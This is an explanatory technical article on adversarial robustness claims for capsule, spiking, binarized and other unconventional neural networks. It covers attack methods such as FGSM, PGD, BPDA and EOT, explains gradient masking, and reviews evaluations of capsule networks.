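# Adversarial robustness claims for capsule, spiking, binarized and other unconventional neural networks

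## What does it mean to call a network inherently robust?

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each possible class and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input to which somebody has deliberately made a small change so that the network gives a wrong answer. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly, shown with an altered copy that looks identical to a person but that the network labels wrongly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the phenomenon this way.

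Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace deliberate attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. Surprisingly, they found a barely visible one for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

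Most defenses against adversarial examples have changed the training process. A smaller line of research, going back to about 2015, claims that certain unusual networks resist these examples by design, without special training. Some of these networks store each weight in a single bit, some have units that communicate in brief pulses, and some compute with light instead of digital logic.

### The perturbation budget

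Every test of robustness fixes a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Measuring the size of a change takes a norm. If an image is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1 and δ is the list of changes, the two norms in common use are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

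A limit on the L-infinity norm caps the change to any single value but lets the attacker change all of them at once. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255, which means each of an image's 3,072 colour values can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A limit on the L2 norm caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay nearly the same.

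Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. Changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses for the same images. Budgets also vary by dataset. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, researchers often allow an L-infinity budget of 0.3 because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank and people can still read the digit afterwards.

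### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. An attacker can turn the same machinery around, holding the weights still and adjusting the pixels to raise the loss. The simplest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

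$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in that direction, which takes one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make an otherwise accurate network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

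One large step can overshoot, since the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and may repeat the run from several points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

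PGD also underlies the best-known defence, adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

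The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained against FGSM, which cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to that attack and shows no resistance to PGD, so they used PGD for the inner maximization.

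### What the attacker has access to

A white-box attack, such as FGSM or PGD, uses the network's parameters and gradients. A black-box attack uses at most the network's outputs, which may be the score of every class or, in the harder case, only the final decision. A transfer attack computes an adversarial example on one network and applies it to another. The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides attacks the same way in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

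Transfer works because different networks share many weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set and made adversarial examples for one of them. When they enlarged the perturbations somewhat, the other network misclassified 43% of the examples, against less than 3% for random noise of the same size. But transfer is usually much weaker than direct attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. A white-box PGD attack of 20 steps cut its accuracy to 45.8%. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples made with 7 steps on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on examples from a copy with ordinary training. The last test alone would have made the network seem almost invulnerable.

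This literature often uses two ready-made attacks. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces a black-box search that doesn't use gradients. The search changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the network closer to an error. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD, a search for the smallest damaging perturbation, and Square Attack. An input counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds.

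### Robust accuracy and what it leaves out

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error, so it depends on which inputs are attacked. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 45 after it. Its robust accuracy is 45%. If the researcher attacks only the 90 images that the network had classified correctly, the attack success rate is 50%, while the error rate over all 100 images is 55%. *DeepFool* (2015) takes a third approach, setting no budget and measuring the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

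A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. The measurement is an upper bound on the true value, since further attacks can lower it but not raise it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

Reported robust accuracy has often been far too high in practice. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from published defence papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. They offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, not a definitive one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists each defence's AutoAttack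 result next to the best known accuracy, because the two can differ. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a checklist of common mistakes but warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on it.

### The claim itself

To call a network inherently robust is to claim that, with ordinary training, it keeps more of its accuracy than a matched baseline at the same perturbation budget, when each faces the strongest attack known for it. A matched baseline is a conventional network of similar size, clean accuracy and training, which researchers attack with equal effort.

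Each condition rules out a misleading claim of robustness. Size matters because Mądry and colleagues found that enlarging an ordinary network, without adversarial training, made it more resistant to one-step attacks. Clean accuracy matters because an attack can't change the output of a network that labels every picture "cat", but such a network is useless. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to predict a single class for every input.

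The condition about attacks is the hardest to meet. PGD may be close to the strongest attack on a conventional network but still fail against one that contains step functions or random sampling, so running the same code on both can be an unequal test. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific network being tested.

Whether a comparison can reveal an inherent advantage also depends on the perturbation budget. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, one-step FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. With the baseline that close to zero, a modest inherent advantage is easier to see at smaller budgets, but it may disappear at larger ones.

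### Four claims that are easy to mistake for it

Accuracy under random noise, such as sensor noise, is very weak evidence of adversarial robustness. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. The digits were hardly readable to a person, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Training on random noise also does little for robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of noise and measured error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples, about the same as the 89.4% without noise.

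**Tolerance of rotation and shift.** Shifting an image one pixel to the left can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, the usual limit on adversarial perturbations. A network may tolerate shifts and rotations well but still fail under a small perturbation chosen pixel by pixel. Attackers can also search for harmful rotations, but that is a different threat and is measured separately.

A detector flags suspicious inputs, whereas robust accuracy measures how often a network labels attacked inputs correctly. Athalye and colleagues included one detection method in their study of defences, but noted that it had not been proposed as a defence as such. Low confidence on attacked inputs is also a form of detection. Goodfellow and colleagues used "resistant" in this sense to describe networks of radial basis units, which respond only near a stored centre.

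Calling a network inherently robust can mean that it tolerates corrupted weights. Memory faults flip stored bits, and analog components drift with age and temperature. Both change the weights θ, whereas an adversarial example changes the input x. A network can therefore lose many of its weights with little effect on its accuracy and still misclassify a carefully altered image.

### Why unusual designs looked promising

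Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse. Take a single linear unit, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the sum by

$$w^\top(x+\eta) - w^\top x = w^\top\eta.$$

If the attacker sets η = ε sign(w), every term shifts the sum in the same direction, and the total change is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Each input changes by at most ε, but the total change grows with the number of inputs. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the sum shifts by 196m. With random signs, the changes would mostly cancel, and for weights of similar size the typical shift would be about 7m, which is why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

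Designers keep deep networks close to linear because nearly linear units are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues summarized the trade-off as "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". On this account, a network with strongly nonlinear parts should be harder to attack, if anyone could train it well.

The linear explanation behind this argument is disputed. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into pieces and the output is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version did not share a piece, and that the network was more nonlinear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that the linear explanation is false. That seems right if the explanation is taken literally, but a looser version may hold. A path can cross many pieces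 whose slopes barely differ, and FGSM would hardly work as well as it does if the gradient at the starting point gave no information about the rest of the path. Still, if near-linearity is only part of the cause of adversarial vulnerability, removing it can be expected to fix only part of the problem.

Biology was the second reason for hope. People do not notice the perturbations that fool artificial networks, and real neurons saturate, fire in pulses and are noisy. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) combined both reasons. It sought networks that would be "intrinsically robust" without adversarial training by forcing their units into a saturating range, where output stops growing with input. The analogy is suggestive at best, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. An image that fools a network but not a person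 is therefore only a failed transfer attack, which is the weakest kind of test.

The table shows what each family of networks does differently and why its supporters expected it to resist attacks. Many of these mechanisms also interfere with the gradients that FGSM and PGD follow. This can produce gradient masking, where the gradients fail to guide the attacker to nearby adversarial examples.

| Family | Mechanism | Promise |
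|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Groups of units encode the parts of an object and their poses, and agreement among them determines the class | Small pixel changes should not make the parts agree on a wrong object |
| Binarized networks | Weights and activations take only two values | Rounding should erase small changes |
| Low-precision networks | Weights or activations have a few bits | The same, at less cost in accuracy |
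| Spiking networks | Units emit pulses when a built-up charge crosses a threshold | Changes too small to alter the pulses should have no effect |
| Random or competing activations | Chance, or a contest among units, decides which units are active | An attacker should find the response hard to predict |
| Analog and photonic hardware | Currents or light do the arithmetic, with physical noise | An attack computed on a digital copy should miss the real device |
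| Dense associative memories | The network compares or pulls inputs towards stored patterns | A slightly altered input should return to the right pattern |
| Radial basis units and distance-based outputs | Response depends on distance from stored centres | Confidence should fall away from familiar inputs |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | Learned curves replace fixed activation functions | Smoother functions should amplify changes less |
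| Continuous-depth networks | A differential equation replaces the stack of layers | Inputs that start close together should stay close |
| Weightless networks | Lookup tables replace weighted sums | There should be no long sum for small changes to build up in |

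## How can a network look robust when it is not?

FGSM and PGD work only if the gradient points towards a mistake. When a network's gradient is zero, wrong or very noisy, these attacks can fail even though adversarial examples lie well within the perturbation budget, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. This is called gradient masking, and a single unit can cause it.

Take a unit with two inputs that outputs

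$$\operatorname{sign}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.05).$$

At x = (0.30, 0.20) the expression in brackets equals 0.05, so the output is +1. The sign function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its derivative at 0.05 is zero, and so is the gradient of any loss computed from the output. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the input never moves. A researcher could run a thousand steps and record an attack success rate of 0%. But lowering x₁ by 0.03 and raising x₂ by 0.03 gives (0.27, 0.23), where the expression equals −0.01 and the output flips to −1.

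To find this change, the attacker can treat the derivative of the sign function as 1. The gradient of the output is then (1, −1), so the output should fall if x₁ decreases and x₂ increases. A single step of 0.03 in that direction gives (0.27, 0.23). The attacker then checks this input on the real unit, which gives the wrong answer.

### How gradients go wrong

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of gradient masking. They call it "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the design of a defence rather than from training. In unconventional networks, most of the risk comes from masking built into the design.

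Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the network contains a step function like the one above. Rounding has the same effect. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains that the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so a heavily quantized network can appear to resist simple gradient attacks. Numerical problems can also shatter gradients in an ordinary network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes convolutional networks, trained on voting data, that were often so confident that they output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Limited floating-point precision then turned the gradients into zeros.

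Stochastic gradients arise when a network makes random choices each time it runs. The gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that feeds its own output back in many times before classifying. The chain rule multiplies one factor per stage, so over 200 stages a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it about 190 million times larger.

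Athalye and colleagues studied nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, to see how common these problems were. All nine argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses, including thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning, relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these defenses completely and the seventh partially, under the conditions set in each paper.

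One of the six broken defenses randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The strongest attack in its original evaluation reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the network had classified correctly, and the new attack reduced it to 0.0%. Another, PixelDefend, used a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one, and its claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 fell to 9%. Defense-GAN was partially broken, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time. The two papers whose claims survived both used forms of adversarial training.

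### Getting a usable gradient back

The trick that defeated the sign unit is known as the straight-through estimator. Many defences first clean up the image with some function g and then pass it to an ordinary classifier f. If g changes the image only slightly, then g(x) ≈ x and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}.$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to alter the original. Athalye and colleagues defeated the JPEG compression defense this way.

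Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, extends the idea to a step function anywhere in the network. Each iteration of the attack has three parts:

1. Run the input forwards through the real network, including every step function, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards to get the gradient, but wherever there is a step function, use the derivative of a similar smooth function.
3. Move the input along this gradient, project it back inside the budget and start again.

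The substitute should appear only on the backward pass, because an attacker who uses it in both directions is attacking a different, smoother network. Athalye and colleagues found that doing so was many times less effective against one defence and did not work at all against another. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more iterations than usual. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the function under attack must already be almost differentiable, and that BPDA is not a general solution for arbitrary discontinuities.

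For networks that make random choices, the standard remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Instead of following the gradient of a single draw, the attacker averages over n draws at every step:

$$\bar g = \frac{\nabla_x J(x, r_1) + \nabla_x J(x, r_2) + \dots + \nabla_x J(x, r_n)}{n}.$$

Here J is the loss, and r₁ to rₙ are separate draws of the network's random choices. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that an input which fools the network on a moderate number of draws will often fool it on new ones too. An attacker therefore does not need to try every random pattern, although the designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many patterns as "computationally impossible".

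A randomized defence can look robust if the attack averages over the randomness at the wrong point. Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs. Its designers tested it by running several attacks and averaging the finished perturbations, which left an accuracy of roughly 57%. However, averaging perturbations from failed attacks usually produces another one that fails. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending process at each step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

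Attacks on some networks need both BPDA and EOT. ME-Net randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. BPDA alone reduced the accuracy of a version without adversarial training to 35%. Adding EOT, with 40 random masks per step, reduced it to 15%.

An attacker can get around vanishing and exploding gradients with a change of variable, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterization. Suppose a defence replaces each input with the nearest image that some generator can produce. The attacker can search over the generator's inputs, so every candidate is an image the defence would leave unchanged. The attacker then doesn't have to differentiate through the defence's long search for the nearest image.

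### Attacking an earlier layer, or another loss

A network can look robust because its last few operations hinder attacks, even though an attacker can skip them. Tramèr and colleagues examined an ensemble in which each network predicts one bit of a code word, and the ensemble picks the class with the nearest code word. The software squashed each output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) and took another logarithm to compute the loss. This sequence is numerically very unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm and used a loss based on the gap between class scores. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from a reported 57% to below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class in turn brought it below 5%.

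Changing only the attack's loss can be enough to expose false robustness. When a network is extremely confident, the standard cross-entropy loss barely changes with the input, but the gap between two class scores still changes. A modified loss of this kind also restored usable gradients in the voting networks.

### Attacking without the network's gradient

A transfer attack avoids the masked gradient because the attacker computes the adversarial example on another network. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* recommends a smooth, full-precision substitute for a quantized target. The substitute should resemble the target as closely as possible, but even retraining the same architecture from a new random start may produce a network with quite different internal representations. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually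 can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

Query-based attacks run on the target network itself but use only its outputs. Score-based versions change the input slightly and estimate a slope from how the class scores change. This can succeed where the exact gradient is zero, for example if a network rounds its final scores in very small steps.

Decision-based versions need only the predicted class. The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the network already gets wrong and moves towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. On the sign unit, an attacker could start at (0.20, 0.30), where the output is −1, and move in a straight line towards (0.30, 0.20). The output flips back at (0.275, 0.225), so the attacker stops just before that point, with a change barely above 0.025 per coordinate. This perturbation is smaller than the one found with the straight-through estimator.

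Such attacks are slow on real images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that more than 100,000 queries per attack is not unusual, and that random networks defeat many of the gradient-free methods available in 2019. But a slow attack still counts. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust than another merely because it takes ten times longer to attack.

### The usual warning signs

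Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. Each contradicts something that must be true of a properly run attack.

- One-step attacks beat iterative attacks. PGD can reach any point that FGSM can reach and many others besides. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. An attacker with full access could always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, so extra information should never hurt.
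- Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace a cat with a picture of a dog.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. On the sign unit, about one in 72 random changes of up to 0.03 per coordinate flips the output, while PGD started from the original input finds nothing.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is still allowed at the larger one.

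The third sign can also be checked with a finite budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same solid grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The code-word ensemble's reported accuracy at this budget was nearly 40%. Its designers saw the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, even though the curve ended far above the roughly 10% that is possible.

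Another check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for one defence that compresses images before classification, and the attack worked about as well as before. The original gradient evidently contained very little information the attacker could use.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned this sort of debugging into six automatic tests, which cover both masked gradients and attacks that fail for more ordinary reasons.

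| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one | Keep the best point found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving noticeably over the last 10 steps | More steps or a larger step size |
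| Transfer failure | The example fools the substitute but not the target | A better substitute or loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | A different loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the "silent success" problem in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries. They also caution that a clean result on all six tests doesn't rule out a stronger attack, just as passing software tests doesn't show that a program has no bugs.

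### Why passing the checklist proves little

Athalye and colleagues said that their five signs might not cover every case of masking, but researchers began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the signs this way, including one on spiking networks, and presents a counterexample.

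Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its designers had run the five checks and found none of the warning signs. Popovic and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a budget of 4/255, a 10-step PGD attack left the plain network with 50.94% accuracy and a noisy version with 60.60%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 noise draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below the plain network's. The same reversal under PGD occurred with every form of the noise they tested, and also in a transformer, though by smaller margins.

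The method probably passed all five checks because the noise degraded the gradient without destroying it. PGD could still make progress, so more steps and larger budgets helped, and it could still beat weak black-box attacks. The checklist is good at catching an attack that has failed completely, but a weakened attack can pass. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, while noting that even the longer list may miss some cases.

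*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector built from spiking units, similarly argues that the detector's gradients are not masked, partly because white-box attacks had a large effect and transfer attacks had almost none. It also reports that stronger gradient attacks had steadily greater effects. These results are reasonable evidence that the gradients carry some information, but weaker evidence that they carry enough to test robustness reliably. Transfer attacks often fail whether or not gradients are masked, and the study leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

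*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) infers "genuine robustness" from the similar success rates of black-box and gradient-based attacks. This seems mistaken, because a white-box attacker knows much more and should usually do clearly better. Similar success rates are a reason to look for a better white-box attack.

### Designing an attack for one network

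By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen of the defences they chose from leading conferences, using existing techniques. In many cases the original researchers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out what attack their own defence required.

They first read the defence's paper and source code to form hypotheses about why the reported attacks failed. They test these with small experiments, such as plotting the loss around a clean image or attacking one component alone. They then write a loss function that expresses the attacker's goal, choose a way to optimize it, and revise both as they learn more. They keep the attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. If the defence combines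 several parts, they look for the one or two that matter.

The attack's loss function needs the most care. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. One of the thirteen defences had a separate detector for each class. It chose the class whose detector gave the highest score and rejected the input if that score was too low. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. This loss was not consistent, because an attacker could increase it by raising every class's score equally, which would not change the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the highest of the others until it ranked first. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

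The choice of optimizer matters too. Against k-winners-take-all, an activation function designed to disrupt gradients, attackers averaged gradient estimates over many nearby points. Guidelines for choosing a loss and an optimizer aren't strict rules, though. Attackers defeated EMPIR, an ensemble of low-precision networks, with a loss they knew to be inconsistent.

Software has not fully replaced hand-designed attacks. AutoAttack had covered four of the same thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, still finds no single procedure that handles masking in deterministic networks, random networks and newer settings such as AI agents. Tramèr and colleagues argue informally that no fixed attack can suffice, because for any given attack somebody can build a network that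 blocks it and is still not robust.

### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack shows that the network is not robust at that input, because anyone can measure the perturbation, run the network and see the wrong answer. This holds even if the attacker found the example by luck or with a crude approximation. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed.

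Even when nothing masks the gradient, a network can look robust because the attack is too weak. Another of the thirteen defences trained an ensemble of networks to disagree with each other, and its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01 after attacks of only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and the same ensemble's accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Three repetitions brought it to 7%, and a different type of attack eventually brought it to zero.

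When an attack fails, researchers can test the attack itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes, and running the attack on a similar network without the supposed protection, where it should succeed. If the network makes random choices, researchers can fix those choices and check that the attack then works. These checks are especially relevant to unusual architectures, because a component added for another purpose, such as saving energy, may stop the attack.

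Gradient masking shows that the original measurement was unreliable, but the network may still be somewhat robust. When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's random preprocessing and attacked the classifier behind it, they couldn't push accuracy below 10% with perturbations of up to 8/255. They considered even this small amount of robustness remarkable because the classifier had not been trained on adversarial examples. They left open whether a stronger attack would remove it.

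Exact verification and certificates avoid the asymmetry because they do not depend on an attacker's skill. Exact verification determines whether any perturbation within the budget changes the answer, while a certificate proves that none does up to some size. A certificate for the sign unit takes one line of arithmetic. If each coordinate can change by at most 0.02, the difference x₁ − x₂ can fall from 0.10 only to 0.06, still above the threshold of 0.05, so no attack can succeed. The arithmetic is far harder for real networks, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* described exact methods in 2019 as often intractable even at modest sizes. Such a proof also generally covers only the specific images the researcher checked.

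## Are capsule networks harder to fool than convolutional networks?

A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition, slides small learned filters over a picture and records how strongly each feature appears at each place. A capsule network groups its neurons into capsules. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), the outputs of each capsule together describe one thing, such as an object or a part of one. These outputs form a vector whose length represents the probability that the thing is in the image and whose direction encodes properties such as position and tilt, known as the pose.

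### Votes, squashing and routing

Each low-level capsule predicts the pose of every object it might belong to. If uᵢ is the output of capsule i, its vote for class j is

$$\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i,$$

where the learned matrix W describes how the part sits within the whole. A nose in a certain position implies a face in a certain position, and a mouth implies one too. In a picture of a real face the two predictions coincide.

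The network combines the votes through a procedure called routing by agreement. In the notation of Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, round t of the routing has three steps:

$$s_j^{(t)} = \sum_i c_{ij}^{(t)}\,\hat u_{j|i}, \qquad v_j^{(t)} = g\big(s_j^{(t)}\big), \qquad c_{ij}^{(t+1)} = \frac{\exp\big(b_{ij} + \sum_{r\le t} v_j^{(r)}\cdot \hat u_{j|i}\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(b_{ik} + \sum_{r\le t} v_k^{(r)}\cdot \hat u_{k|i}\big)}.$$

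The network adds up the votes for each class using the weights c, squashes the sum, and then gives more weight to votes that point the same way as the result. The terms b are starting preferences, often zero. The squashing function g keeps the direction of a vector and forces its length below 1:

$$g(s) = \frac{\|s\|^2}{1+\|s\|^2}\,\frac{s}{\|s\|}.$$

Suppose three parts vote on two classes, A and B, and every vote is an arrow of length 2. The votes for A all point the same way, while the votes for B point in three directions 120 degrees apart. Each vote starts with a weight of 0.5. The weighted votes for A add up to an arrow of length 3, which squashing reduces to 0.9, and the votes for B cancel out. The agreement term for each A vote is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which raises its weight to 0.86, and in the next round the length for A is 0.96. The length for B stays at zero, although its votes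 are as long as A's.

People expected capsules to resist attack because an attacker who wants the answer B has to turn the scattered votes until they line up, and random changes to the pixels would hardly ever do that. But attackers don't choose changes at random, and all the votes come from the same earlier convolutional layers, so a single well-chosen change to the image can turn many of them at once.

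### The original claim

Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, made the first prominent claim that capsules are robust. Their version stores each pose as a 4×4 matrix and uses a separate number a for the probability that the part or object is present. Routing becomes a clustering problem. For each higher capsule j, the network looks for a tight cluster among the votes Vᵢⱼ, alternating between two steps of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

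$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i a_i r_{ij} V_{ij}}{\sum_i a_i r_{ij}}, \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{a_j\,p_j(V_{ij})}{\sum_k a_k\,p_k(V_{ik})}.$$

Here μⱼ is the centre of the cluster, rᵢⱼ is the share of capsule i assigned to capsule j, and pⱼ is the density of the vote under a bell curve fitted to that cluster. The network also refits the width of each bell curve, and a higher capsule switches on if its cluster is tight enough. Routing usually takes three rounds.

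They tested the design on smallNORB, a set of greyscale stereo photographs of toys in five classes, using FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD that starts from the original image. Both attacks did much less damage to the capsule network than to a convolutional baseline at the same ε. The paper shows these results mainly as curves. It also reports that untargeted FGSM, which counts any wrong answer as a success, pushed the convolutional network's accuracy well below chance (20%) with ε as small as 0.2, while the capsule network's accuracy never fell below 20%.

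The baseline had 4.2 million parameters and a clean error rate of 5.2%, while the capsule network had 310,000 parameters and a clean error rate of 1.8%. This mismatch probably matters little, because larger ordinary networks tend to resist one-step attacks better and the gap in clean accuracy is small compared with the effect of the attack.

The 20% floor is more worrying. An effective untargeted attack should drive accuracy towards zero, because four of the five possible answers are wrong, yet Hinton and colleagues mention the floor as a point in the capsules' favour. Accuracy that levels off at chance suggests that the attack degrades the image without pushing it towards a wrong class. This is a reason to try a stronger attack, though it doesn't prove that the gradient was misleading, since a single large FGSM step can have the same effect on any network.

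A check for numerical problems showed that the capsule network's gradient contained a smaller percentage of zeros than the baseline's. Its values were smaller by about two orders of magnitude, compared with sixteen in an earlier defence whose gradients had failed. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a factor of 100 should not matter. However, this check can't detect gradients that point the wrong way, only those that have vanished.

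Their last experiment raises the same worry. They generated adversarial examples on one convolutional network and applied them to the capsule network and to a second convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network. Its advantage thus appeared only when the attack had to use the capsule network's own gradient.

### Four attacks on matched networks

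In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) ran a broader comparison of capsule and convolutional networks on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The two types of network differed in clean accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points on any dataset.

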